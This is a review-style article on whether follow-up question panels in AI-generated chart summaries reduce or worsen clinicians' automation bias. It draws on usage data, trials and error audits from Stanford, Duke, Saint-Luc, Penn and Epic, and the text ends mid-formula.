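# Follow-up question panels in AI chart summaries and automation bias among clinicians

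## What chart summaries, question panels and automation bias are

An electronic health record (EHR), or chart, is the digital file of a patient's notes, results, orders and medications. Hospitals increasingly give clinicians chart summaries, in which a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) condenses part or all of that file. Some hospitals add a follow-up question panel, an optional box where clinicians can type questions about the chart for a language model to answer. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than it merits and to check it too little. A question panel could reduce or increase this bias, and there is little direct evidence on which it does.

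For example, a hospital doctor might start her shift with a patient she has never met, a 70-year-old man who came in overnight with fever and confusion. She wants to do a lumbar puncture, which can cause bleeding around the spine in someone on a blood thinner. According to the AI summary, his cardiologist stopped apixaban, a blood thinner, in March. She doubts this because the summary also lists atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat for which many patients take a blood thinner for life. She can read the chart from the March note onward, ask the question panel whether he is on a blood thinner, or start the procedure without checking.

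Suppose the cardiologist restarted the drug in April, but the summary omits the letter recording this. A clinician who read the record would probably find the letter. The panel might also find it, if the letter is among the documents given to the model, but it might instead repeat, in more confident wording, that the drug was stopped in March. Verification means checking an AI statement against its source, which requires opening the record. Asking the AI again is not verification, even if the answer is good.

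### How a summary and an answer come about

Summaries and panel answers come out of much the same process. Software selects records, the records reach the model, and the model writes.

The chart data for a summary is selected before the model writes anything. In ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine built for its own clinicians, the user picks the data sources and time range from a menu (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*). In a ready-made summary, someone has usually made that choice in advance, and it can matter a great deal. *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (Lin, 2026), a physician's conference notes, describes a case from Hartford in which the summary drew mainly on written notes. It mentioned a patient's weight loss but left out the lung mass that a radiology study had shown. This is a summary omission, meaning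 a clinically relevant fact that is in the chart but missing from the AI text. A question panel limited to the same notes could not have supplied the mass either, whatever the clinician asked.

The selected records can reach the model in two ways. Software can load them whole into the context window, the text a model can take in at one time. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* puts the upper limit at twenty million tokens, or word fragments, and if a record is too long for the chosen model, the software splits it and processes the pieces in parallel. The other way is retrieval, in which the model sends queries to the record system and works from what comes back. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The model consistently chose the correct query tools on six infection-control tasks, an encouraging result,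 though the test covered only eight patients. One risk of retrieval is that a note no query returns cannot influence the answer, and a clinician reading a fluent reply may have no sign that anything is missing.

The model then writes the summary, which can include claims the chart does not support. Shah and colleagues divide these unsupported claims into hallucinations, such as a procedure that nobody documented, and inaccuracies, such as a lab value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5. The fault in the example's apixaban line is instead the missing April letter. A checker who looked only for unsupported claims would pass the line, because the cardiologist did stop the drug in March.

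With a question panel, the clinician sets the task, whereas a fixed summary runs the same prompt on every chart. A hospital can test a fixed prompt by assembling test patients, having experts write the right answers, and comparing the summaries with those answers. It cannot do this for questions nobody has asked yet, and Shah and colleagues concede that no set of benchmarks can anticipate every use of an open chat box. Because the clinician chooses the questions, a panel mostly addresses doubts that the clinician already has. The doctor in the example suspected the apixaban line, but a reader of the Hartford summary who had no reason to think of a lung mass might never have asked about one.

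Diagnostic advice is different from both chart summaries and question panels. Anyone can check whether the April letter exists by opening the file, but the chart may not show whether the patient has meningitis. Most research on automation bias in medicine concerns advice about the patient, so we can only infer how its results apply to panels. Some products combine answers about the chart with advice. *New AI tool helps doctors to sift and synthesize patient data* (Otto, 2026) reports that Penn Medicine's Chart Hero can suggest courses of action if a clinician asks. Other products have a grounding restriction, a rule that the model may answer only from the patient's chart.

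### How far the tools have spread

Summaries are already routine in American hospitals, largely because of Epic, which sells the record system with the largest share of the country's acute-care market. Its AI for clinicians, called Art, includes a summary feature named Insights. At a customer event on 4 February 2026, Epic reported that clinicians were using Insights over 16 million times a month, nearly three times the figure for November 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. By August more than 300 health systems had Epic's summaries for clinicians and nurses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic also said that 68% of surveyed users had found new patient information in visit summaries that included notes from other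 organisations. That figure comes from a vendor's survey, which couldn't measure how much the summaries left out because users could report only what they found.

Pennic (2026) reports in *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* that, across 12 organisations that use Epic, fewer than a quarter of the clinicians who had adopted AI tools agreed that they had received adequate training in managing AI-generated content. Not every rollout has succeeded. Lin notes that hospital teams at Hartford were delighted with drafts of the hospital course, but use in outpatient clinics dropped quickly and the organisation shelved the outpatient version. The complaint about the outpatient summaries was that they were incomplete and less relevant, rather than wrong.

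Panels are newer, and the public figures for them are much smaller. In December 2025 Becker's Hospital Review reported that Epic planned a conversational search across notes, orders, medications, imaging and billing data. *Epic says AI charting for clinicians gets strong feedback* (Southwick, 2026) describes a pilot of "conversational chat within the chart" that Epic began at Tampa General Hospital in March 2026. Doctors in the pilot ask questions aloud about anything from allergies to which migraine treatments have already failed. In August Epic was still adding a feature for speaking to Art. Fierce Healthcare's long account of that month's announcements includes no results from Tampa and no count of hospitals with chart chat, so the pilot's current status is unclear.

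OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), dated 1 September, announced a link between Epic charts and ChatGPT for Healthcare, with seven launch partners including HCA Healthcare and Cedars-Sinai. Clinicians can ask what has changed since the last visit, and the reply cites supporting material in the chart. Epic said publicly that the link uses freely available interfaces, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reported. This suggests that other developers could build something similar.

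In OpenAI's evaluation, physicians gave 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical uses and judged 99.1% of responses safe. The lowest score was 97.9%, for medication history and safety review, the category that includes the apixaban question. About one in fifty responses in that category was not rated safe. The ratings do not measure whether a busy clinician would notice such a response.

Chart Hero, still on trial in January 2026, appears as a sidebar in Penn's record system and links its statements to the chart. Otto counted 10 clinicians testing it in August 2025 and 30 in January 2026, while the project's own page, Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero*, gives over 50 users for January and over 1,000 outputs in the first three months. The company Ambience sells both Patient Recap, which writes a summary before the visit, and Chart Chat, which answers questions. Becker's Hospital Review's *With Chart Chat,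 Ambience aims to unlock AI ‘magic’* reported in August 2025 that the company planned to reach nearly 1,000 clinicians at a dozen health systems by the end of that year. Chart Chat's answers draw on BMJ Best Practice, a medical reference work, as well as the chart. In Europe, Griot et al.'s *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* describes an assistant that runs entirely inside a hospital's secure network.

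### Automation bias and how to measure it

Researchers classify automation bias errors by what the clinician did. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the doctor trusts the apixaban line and puts in the needle. An omission error is missing something because the automation did not flag it, as when a clinician reads a summary like Hartford's and never looks at the scan. This differs from a summary omission, which is a gap in the AI text. A careful clinician can still notice what the summary left out and avoid the error.

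Research on human decisions with AI in general uses related terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance is an outcome, and automation bias is one of several causes. A doctor who opens three notes, finds nothing to contradict an incorrect summary and then acts on it has over-relied on the AI by this definition, but it would be odd to call that doctor biased.

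To put numbers on reliance, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, defined two fractions. The clinician first answers alone, then sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the AI could have helped:

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{cases where the clinician then adopted the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

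Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the AI could have done harm:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{cases where the clinician kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

A hypothetical doctor answers 100 questions about charts. Her first answer and the AI's are both right in 55 of them, and both wrong in the same way in 5. In 30, her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right. She switches to the AI's answer in 24 of these, so her RAIR is 24/30, or 0.8. In the last 10, her first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. She keeps her answer in only 4 of these, so her RSR is 4/10, or 0.4.

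If she changes nothing where she and the AI agreed, her score rises from 65 correct answers to 83, but she would have scored 85 by copying every AI answer without reading it. Her RAIR would then have been 1 and her RSR 0. If she had ignored the AI altogether, her RAIR would have been 0, her RSR 1 and her score 65. A high value on one fraction alone can therefore come from trusting or distrusting the AI indiscriminately. Only a doctor with 1 on both fractions reaches 95, which requires telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats that pair of values as the ideal for this reason.

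The fractions leave out cases where the human and the AI agree at the outset because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out, agreement is not clear evidence of reliance. Suppose an experimenter records the doctor's first answer after she has read the summary but before she opens the panel. If the summary has misled her and the panel repeats the mistake, her first answer already matches the AI's. Neither fraction then includes the case, though a study of panels should catch this failure. Omissions from the summary are also hard to score this way, because there is no AI answer to accept or reject unless someone asks about the missing fact.

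### Two hypotheses about the panel

One hypothesis is that clinicians let doubtful lines pass because they do not have the minutes it takes to search the chart, and that a panel that leads them to the right note in seconds makes it practical to check. The rival hypothesis is that clinicians use the panel instead of checking the chart. A doctor asks a question, gets a second AI answer that agrees with the summary, and feels that she has checked, although both texts may rest on the same incomplete records.

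Reports of saved time do not separate time saved on searching from time saved on verification. A family doctor told Becker's Hospital Review that Chart Chat answers in seconds what could take minutes of searching, and a Penn radiologist estimated for Otto that Chart Hero saves up to two hours on some days. Some of that time had gone to finding the right document, and some had presumably gone to reading it, which is how clinicians verify an answer.

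Research on AI explanations gives some reason to take the replacement hypothesis seriously. Developers hoped that a model's account of its reasoning would help people judge when to trust it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviewed the experiments and found that explanations had often failed to do this. In many studies they had made reliance less appropriate, though some studies found a benefit. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who used the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence relied on it less. The correlation with explanation use was weak (0.26), and the link with evidence use may arise because wary people check evidence more often. A panel answer is also only analogous to an explanation, and an opened note to evidence.

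The hypotheses predict different behaviour. If the panel makes checking easier, clinicians with a panel should open the relevant source notes more often and catch more seeded errors, which researchers deliberately place in the AI text. If it replaces checking, they should open fewer notes and feel more confident in the erroneous text they fail to catch. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* leaves clinicians responsible for reviewing the underlying record, on the assumption that they will check it.

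## What clinicians ask the panel and how often they use it

Both hypotheses about the panel depend on how clinicians use it. Three hospital systems (Stanford, Duke and the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels) each built a panel, sorted the questions clinicians asked and published detailed usage figures. Clinicians mostly asked for summaries and single facts. None of the three systems published how often clinicians opened a source note afterwards.

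### How many clinicians use a panel

Stanford opened ChatEHR's chat window on 9 September 2025 to about 7,000 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and asked them to watch a training video first. Shah and colleagues report that 1,075 people, about 15% of those eligible, completed the training. They call all 1,075 routine users, but their breakdown by role adds up to only 815 people who had used the window at least once. About 729 had used it in two or more weeks. On a given day, roughly 100 people used it and asked roughly three questions each.

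Use has grown since then. *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient records* (Trang, 2026) reports 1,450 users in mid-January, and Shah Lab reports more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions as of July 2026. That averages about 44 sessions per user since the launch, or roughly one a week, though people who joined later had less time to use it.

Duke's panel, Scout, searches the whole record and attaches a citation to each claim. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues counted 213 users and 6,641 queries between 22 September and 31 December 2025. Users averaged about two questions a week, and by the end of that period about 70 people were active in a typical week.

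Saint-Luc first piloted the assistant with 28 senior physicians for one month. Eighteen used it daily, and five gave up after a first look. The pilot physicians were volunteers, and Griot et al. suspect that curiosity and enthusiasm for technology explain some of their heavy use. The hospital then offered the assistant to all physicians, nurses and students, and Griot et al. counted 1,028 users and 14,910 conversations from 8 May to 13 October 2025. About half of the users (532) were active at least once a week.

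Less usage data is available from Philadelphia. Trang counted around 70 clinicians testing Chart Hero at Penn in January 2026. CHIPPER, an assistant from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, was still in technical development according to *Inside CHIPPER* in Becker's Hospital Review. No usage results appear to be public.

### What they ask

The three hospitals used different categories, so the rows below match only roughly.

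| | ChatEHR, Stanford | Scout, Duke | Assistant at Saint-Luc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Shah and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Griot et al. |
| Summaries and broad chart review | 30% | 54% | 27% |
| Looking up specific information | 28% | 31% | 37% |
| Clinical reasoning or decision support | no separate figure | 9% | 11% |
| Feedback | from about 5% of users | on 4.2% of queries | on under 1% of replies |

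Language models sorted the queries in all three places. When two Stanford clinicians checked 100 queries, they agreed with the model's label for the medical task 73.5% of the time on average, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Duke also allowed a query to be assigned to several categories. Its other categories included registries and forms (1,110 queries) and patterns over time (1,375 queries).

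One typical question at Stanford was whether a patient had recently had chemotherapy. Trang's other examples are hospital doctors asking who placed a tube or catheter and imaging specialists asking why a patient needs a scan. Diagnostic radiology and infectious diseases were Stanford's heaviest users, followed by nuclear medicine. Doctors in these fields often have to understand the chart of a patient they have never treated. Penn's developers left Chart Hero's abilities vague to see what testers would try. According to Penn Medicine, testers most often used it to find a patient's history, prepare for a new patient's visit and get general summaries.

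Clinicians therefore often used the panel to produce a new summary rather than to question an existing one. Between a quarter and a half of the questions produced new AI text that also needed checking. Look-ups are closer to the doctor's question about apixaban, but a clinician may look up a drug because she doubts the summary or because she needs the fact. None of the hospitals separated these two kinds of look-up, so we can't tell from these figures how often clinicians use a panel to check what an AI has told them.

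Requests for advice were less common. At Duke, 567 queries concerned clinical reasoning and decision support. At Saint-Luc, diagnosis made up 25% of conversations in the pilot. One physician in the pilot asked the assistant to explain a drop in a patient's oxygen level, and the causes it suggested included tuberculosis, which the team had not considered. In the hospital-wide figures, clinical decision support was down to 11%, even though the assistant can search the medical literature. Most questions to panels therefore seem to have answers that a clinician could confirm by opening the chart.

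The panel can find an answer only if the user has loaded the records that contain it. At Stanford, a little over half of sessions included records from outside organisations, and only a third included every available type of data. If the cardiologist who restarted apixaban worked at another organisation, the April letter could have been missing from nearly half of sessions.

The panel can be very useful when the outside records are loaded. A ChatEHR pilot user described a lymph node biopsy on which almost 70 stains had failed to identify the type of cancer. ChatEHR found a diagnosis of sarcomatoid squamous cell carcinoma from another institution. The team then showed the case to skin pathology specialists and reached a definitive diagnosis. This is one anecdote from an enthusiastic user, but it describes a good way to use a panel, because the team used the answer to find something they had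 missed and then confirmed it by other means.

### What a single-question session can show

About 75% of ChatEHR sessions consisted of one question and one answer. Shah and colleagues also report 23,633 model replies across 16,427 conversations up to 1 December, an average of 1.4 per conversation. If three quarters of the conversations had only one reply, the rest averaged just under three. At Saint-Luc, conversations averaged 1.7 replies in the pilot and seem to have averaged about 1.4 after the wider rollout.

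Shah and colleagues take the short sessions to mean that clinicians use the tool to retrieve and summarise information rather than to reason with it. That is plausible and fits the kinds of questions clinicians asked, but short sessions are equally consistent with uncritical acceptance of the answers. Suppose the doctor asks whether her patient is on a blood thinner, reads that he stopped apixaban in March, and closes the panel. The session is equally short whether she then opens the cardiology notes, finds the April letter and postpones the lumbar puncture, or does the puncture without checking.

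A longer session is no better evidence that a doctor checked the patient's record, since she may use the second turn only to ask the model whether it is sure. To find out, a hospital would have to match the panel's log with the record system's log of which documents she opened.

*From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how clinicians read the answers. The researchers watched 12 clinicians work through two complicated cases with access to a language model. In 86% of encounters the clinicians used the model to look up facts such as doses and contraindications, and in 70% they scanned the reply for a keyword or number instead of reading it through. One clinician stated a complete antibiotic plan aloud, asked the model about vancomycin dosing in kidney disease, and stopped reading when the dose appeared. This clinician described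 "looking for the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay".

This way of reading could be dangerous with the apixaban answer. A doctor who wants to go ahead with a lumbar puncture hopes to read that her patient is off blood thinners, and she would read that in the March sentence. However, Rahdari and colleagues observed at most 24 encounters, and the questions were about treatment, not the contents of a chart. Clinicians may read chart answers more carefully, or less carefully because the questions seem simpler.

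User feedback is also inconclusive, because clinicians can't report errors they don't notice. About two thirds of the ratings at Stanford were positive, as were 62.5% at Duke and 47% at Saint-Luc after the pilot. Stanford's summaries averaged more than two unsupported claims each, so most of these claims almost certainly drew no complaint.

An unreported error is not necessarily one the clinician missed. Griot et al. suggest several reasons for giving no feedback, including lack of time, the extra clicks and answers that were good enough. Users rated 5.8% of replies in the Saint-Luc pilot but under 1% in routine use. Griot et al. attribute the higher pilot rate to the choice of volunteers and to the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently when they know someone is studying them.

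### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Comparing how many errors users and non-users of the panel catch would be misleading, even in a hospital with thousands of each. Clinicians choose whether to use the panel, and those who do may differ from the rest in ways that affect how well they check the summaries.

Suppose that careful clinicians catch 60% of errors in AI summaries and hurried ones catch 30%, and that the panel makes no difference to either. If two thirds of panel users are careful but only one third of non-users are, users will catch 50% of errors and non-users 40%, so the panel will appear to help. If the panel's users were mainly hurried clinicians instead, it would appear harmful.

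Following the same clinician over time doesn't remove the problem, because she may open the panel for patients with long, complicated charts or on days when she has no time to read. Her errors would then reflect the difficult chart or the lack of time as well as any effect of the panel. The groups at Stanford also differ by specialty, and a radiologist looking for the reason for a scan is doing different work from a family doctor reviewing a patient of twenty years.

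### What happened when researchers assigned the tool

Gao and colleagues avoided self-selection within their trial by deciding who would use Scout on which charts. Senior physicians in seven specialties each designed a task based on routine work and picked ten charts for it. One such task was preparing a patient's case for a tumour board, where specialists discuss cancer treatment. Twenty participants who said they did not know the patients each completed five charts with Scout and five with the record system alone, for a total of 200 cases. They were randomly assigned to start with or without Scout. This design, called a crossover trial, allows each person's work with the tool to be compared with their own work without it.

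The average time per case fell 37.6%, from 9.67 minutes to 6.03. Participants' average workload rating on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire scored here from 0 to 100, fell from 32.8 to 24.1. Effort and mental demand fell the most, while frustration hardly changed.

Senior physicians then scored the finished work from 0 to 10 without knowing which tool had produced it. Gao and colleagues had decided in advance to count Scout as non-inferior, or not meaningfully worse, if the data ruled out a loss of more than half a point. Scout met this standard for accuracy, completeness and relevance, and its completeness scores were 0.84 points higher. For each task, though, the only grader was the physician who had designed it.

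These are good results for Scout as a tool, but they provide little evidence about automation bias. Scout made few errors in the trial, so a participant who copied its answers without reading the sources could have scored about as well as one who checked every line. Gao and colleagues did not seed the answers with errors, and their outcomes did not include how often participants opened Scout's evidence cards, which show the passages behind a claim. They also told participants to verify their work when using Scout, and a doctor on a busy ward may not get that reminder.

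Participants rated their own performance 4.8 points lower with Scout on a 100-point scale, although the graders found no loss of quality. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who search a chart themselves become familiar with the material and feel more ownership of the result. They add that participants had only brief training, so the gap might close with practice.

The lower ratings are weak evidence against the idea that a panel makes clinicians overconfident. Under the replacement hypothesis, clinicians would trust the particular answers that are wrong too much, and an average over mostly correct answers could hide this. Clinicians who feel uneasy about an answer also may not open the note behind it.

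The time saved has the same ambiguity as in the reports from Penn and Ambience, because the trial timed whole tasks and did not separate searching from reading. Shah and colleagues valued ChatEHR's chat window at about $2.2 million a year by assuming that each query saves 10 minutes, whereas Scout saved a measured 3.6 minutes on an entire task. Gao and colleagues kept the trial tasks short and argue that real tasks may offer more room for savings. CHIBE's *Penn Medicine makes patient care easier with ChatGPT-like tool for medical records* reports that chart review before a visit can take up to 45 minutes, but Penn Medicine was still evaluating Chart Hero's savings in January 2026.

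### Is chat a good interface for clinical work?

The chat format itself may be part of the problem. Clinicians have to think of the question, and the replies are usually paragraphs, which busy people skim. Rahdari and colleagues point out that designers borrowed the format from messaging bots. The researchers showed clinicians 14 mock-ups of other ways to present the same kind of advice. The clinicians preferred tables, cards and scores that kept every relevant factor in view, and they disliked designs that made them zoom or open layers to find information.

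Changing how clinicians wrote their questions also seemed to help. Rahdari and colleagues asked five of the 12 to prompt the model with a note like one they would write to a specialist for a real consultation. These clinicians read the model's recommendations more closely and checked whether it had understood their main concern. It is hard to know how much the note itself contributed, because there were only five clinicians, they were closely guided, and the model's role had also changed to that of a specialist.

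A physician in the Saint-Luc pilot made a similar complaint about chart questions. The assistant had confused preventive and therapeutic doses of a blood thinner and put events in the wrong order. The physician suggested that people use the record system's own timeline for questions about past treatment. This is sensible advice for the apixaban question because, if both orders were in the system, a medication timeline would show that the drug stopped in March and restarted in April, and the doctor would not have to rely on an AI-written answer.

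The main argument for chat is that nobody can build a display for every question. Gao and colleagues argue that clinical work is too varied and unpredictable for a collection of single-purpose tools. The Stanford data support them, since Shah and colleagues found 849 clusters of medical tasks in under three months of queries. Penn's chief health information officer, Srinath Adusumalli, told Trang that Penn started building Chart Hero because the products then on sale produced only fixed summaries. Rahdari and colleagues found that clinicians did not mind typing, because the case stayed visible while they typed. These clinicians asked at least one follow-up question in about 40% of encounters.

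Hospitals can combine the two approaches by turning common questions into fixed outputs. Penn's team learned that breast radiologists put a lot of effort into summarising outside scans for a second reading, and built them a structured summary that appears with one click. At Stanford, automations that run a fixed prompt on many charts made up 60% of ChatEHR's usage by July 2026, and the chat window made up 40%.

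A fixed output also helps catch omissions, since it can show a lung mass to a clinician who would never have asked about one, but only if its designers thought to include imaging. At Stanford, people can also try out queries in the chat window to look for tasks worth automating.

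## Errors in summaries and whether a follow-up question can reveal them

A follow-up question panel can reveal some kinds of errors in a summary more easily than others. An AI judge flagged an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per ChatEHR summary, though many were probably false alarms. Omissions seem to be more common, and a follow-up question is least likely to reveal them because the clinician first has to suspect that something is missing.

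### How many claims the chart does not support

Shah and colleagues analysed 719 summaries that clinicians requested in ChatEHR's chat window between September and December 2025. They found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, made up of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. Half of the summaries contained one unsupported claim or none, so the other half must have averaged about four. An earlier analysis of 447 summaries from the pilot gave a similar average of 2.49.

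A manual review during the pilot found that the errors mostly concerned the order of events, numbers such as lab values, who had done what, and the overall plan of care. A summary might get the plan of care wrong by describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. A clinician can usually check a number by looking at one lab result, but might have to read several notes to check a care plan.

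The counts come from an automated method that Shah and colleagues adapted from a system called VeriFact. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, designed it to imitate the way a clinician checks a text against the chart:

1. A language model splits the text into short statements that each make one claim, such as "The patient has a history of COPD".
2. The same model splits the notes in the chart into facts, and the software stores these in a searchable database with their dates and the type of note they came from.
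3. For each statement, the software retrieves the facts closest to it in wording and meaning. In the best versions it retrieved 50.
4. A language model acting as judge compares the statement with those facts. It labels the statement "supported", "not supported" (the facts contradict it or support only part of it) or "not addressed" (the facts do not mention it).
5. The software reports the share of statements with each label and the judge's reasons.

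In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for a patient's breathing tube. According to the retrieved nursing notes, staff had intubated the patient for a procedure, so the judge labelled the statement "not supported".

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians per statement. For AI-written summaries, VeriFact's labels matched the clinicians' final verdict on up to 92.7% of sentences, while the clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7%. However, most of the statements were supported, and those were easy to agree on. Agreement between clinicians was 34% on single claims from AI-written summaries that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported". The clinicians' verdicts are therefore least certain on possible errors, which matter most here.

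The labelling took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. At that rate, a clinician would need more than an hour to check a summary with 30 claims, which is why hospitals want an AI judge to do it.

Shah and colleagues simplified the method. Their software cuts the summary and the record into pieces of 500 characters and retrieves up to 200 pieces of the record for each piece of the summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then checks whether the record directly supports every clinically relevant fact. Under its instructions, a fact counts as unsupported if a reader would need outside medical knowledge to infer it, so a summary that called a patient diabetic on the basis of lab results and prescriptions could fail even if the patient had diabetes. Shah and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged claims a clinician confirmed as errors.

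### What Duke found when it checked the judge

Gao and colleagues at Duke ran Stanford's prompts on 70 of Scout's outputs, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It flagged 51 claims as unsupported, or about 0.7 per output. To check the judge on a small scale, they reviewed by hand all 187 claims in the outputs for five patients. All 170 claims the judge had labelled as supported were supported, but so were 11 of the 17 it had flagged.

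In some of these false alarms, the judge missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly. In others, it marked a fair paraphrase as an error or flagged the omission of something irrelevant to the task. Two of the six remaining claims were true but lacked a proper citation, so only four of the 17 were wrong about the patient. The real mistakes were mainly symptoms listed in the wrong category and old information that newer notes contradicted. The line about apixaban is an example of old information.

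If ChatEHR's judge raised false alarms as often as Duke's, only about 0.8 of the 2.33 flagged claims per summary would really be unsupported by the chart. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only 17 flagged claims. The share that were really unsupported could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 59%, or 0.4 to 1.4 per summary. The two hospitals also used different judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may be more accurate than GPT-4.1. But Duke's judge compared each doubtful passage with the full documents before flagging it, while Stanford's had only the retrieved pieces, which could have led to more false alarms at Stanford.

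The 2.33 figure seems likely to be an overestimate, but the true value could be higher, because the judge may accept an outdated claim as supported if the search fails to retrieve a newer note. The figure also excludes omissions, since VeriFact and its adaptations check only what the summary contains.

### What summaries leave out

To find an omission, someone has to know what the summary should have included. For this, Stanford's pilot of MedAgentBrief relied on the patients' treating physicians. MedAgentBrief drafts the part of a discharge summary that covers the hospital stay. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) describe how a language model writes a first draft from the admission note and the last progress note. It then works through the other notes in date order, adding important information and tagging each addition with its source. Finally,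 the model checks for unsupported claims.

Eleven physicians on a 24-bed unit received AI-drafted discharge summaries for ten weeks from August 2025. They used the AI text for 219 of 384 discharges (57%) and gave feedback on 100 drafts. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that they found omissions in 25 of those drafts, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They judged that 88 could have done no harm if left unedited, and rated none as likely to cause severe harm.

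One physician rated a draft as likely to cause moderate harm because of an omission. The draft reported that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral drug was a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. A doctor who read only the draft could have mistaken the oral drug for a continuation of the treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

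These results are encouraging but probably somewhat optimistic. Of the 100 drafts with feedback, 88 were among the 219 that physicians had used and only 12 were among the 165 they had not. If physicians tended to reject the worst drafts, the feedback mostly missed them. The feedback also includes only the errors that physicians noticed.

Grolleau and colleagues had earlier tested for omissions more strictly. For each of 30 patients, senior physicians chose three facts that no good summary should leave out, such as a new diagnosis or a change of treatment. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 48% for including these facts when it wrote the summaries from a single prompt and 65% when it used the MedAgentBrief workflow. Stronger models generally did better, but omissions remained more common than contradictions. One summary with a contradiction described a patient's switch from fondaparinux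 to apixaban, both blood thinners, as simply starting apixaban. A reader would not have learned about the earlier drug or why the doctors changed it.

### Panel answers are incomplete too

A panel could fill these gaps if its own answers were complete. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*. They used a language model to write questions a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, and to answer them from the patient's earlier notes. After physicians checked the questions and answers, 508 questions about Stanford patients remained. The typical answer contained five facts, often from different visits.

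Nine models answered the questions, each with five ways of selecting the notes. Answers from the best combination, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, included 78% of the expected facts, compared with 28% for the worst. In a sample of 50 answers, 99.2% of the facts stated were faithful to the record. Cahoon and colleagues also found that scoring against one reference answer understates what models can do, because clinicians differ on what a good answer should include. The real gap is therefore probably smaller than the 22% of expected facts that the best combination missed, and newer models may have narrowed it further.

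The typical panel answer thus seems to be true but incomplete, like the summary's line about apixaban. Omissions are also hard to ask about because they leave nothing on the page for a clinician to notice, whereas a wrong potassium value may look odd enough to check. If the summary had also left out atrial fibrillation, the doctor in the example might have had no reason to ask a question.

She could ask a broad question, such as what else she should know about the patient. She could do this without suspecting a specific omission, but the model would again have to select what is important, and it may leave out the same fact for the same reason. A fixed set of questions for each procedure would be safer. Before every lumbar puncture, for example, the panel could check for blood thinners, a recent platelet count and earlier spinal surgery, whether or not anyone had doubts.

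### Why a second answer is a weak check

If the doctor asks a follow-up question and the panel's answer matches the summary, how much that should reassure her depends on whether the two texts tend to contain the same errors. They often will if the same model wrote both from the same notes. If the software did not retrieve the April letter, neither text can mention it. If the model misreads an old medication list that someone copied into a new note, it may well misread it again. Errors in the chart itself also carry over into both texts.

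Some errors are less likely to recur. A model that gets a digit wrong while condensing hundreds of notes may copy the number correctly when a clinician asks about that one result. A second answer would probably help most with numbers and least with the order of events, among the error types found at Stanford, because the notes themselves make the order hard to work out. This is a guess, since Shah and colleagues did not ask follow-up questions about the errors they found.

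Repeating a question to the same model exposes some errors but not others. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult diagnostic cases with a clinician's suggestions, some of them harmful, and ran each case 20 times. On average, the models repeated 54.6% of the moderately harmful suggestions in at least one run, and 23% in more than half of the runs. Asking again would therefore have exposed many of these errors, but a substantial minority would usually have recurred. The experiment concerned diagnostic advice, and the errors came from the clinician's input rather than from a chart.

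A different model is likely to be a better check. Grolleau and colleagues had ten models vote on whether a summary included each of the facts physicians had chosen. The vote matched the majority view of seven physicians more closely than any single model did. It also did at least as well as a single physician, with a kappa of 0.81 compared with 0.67 for the average physician. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Voting improves accuracy only if the models make different mistakes. But in this test, physicians had already decided which facts to look for. Ten models given the same incomplete records would all have missed the April letter.

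An invented example shows how much shared errors matter. Imagine 1,000 statements in AI summaries, of which 10% are wrong. A clinician asks the panel about every one, and it confirms 98% of the true statements. Let *r* be the share of wrong statements that it also confirms, repeating the summary's error. The chance that a confirmed statement is wrong is then

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{confirmed})=\frac{0.10\,r}{0.10\,r+0.90\times 0.98}$$

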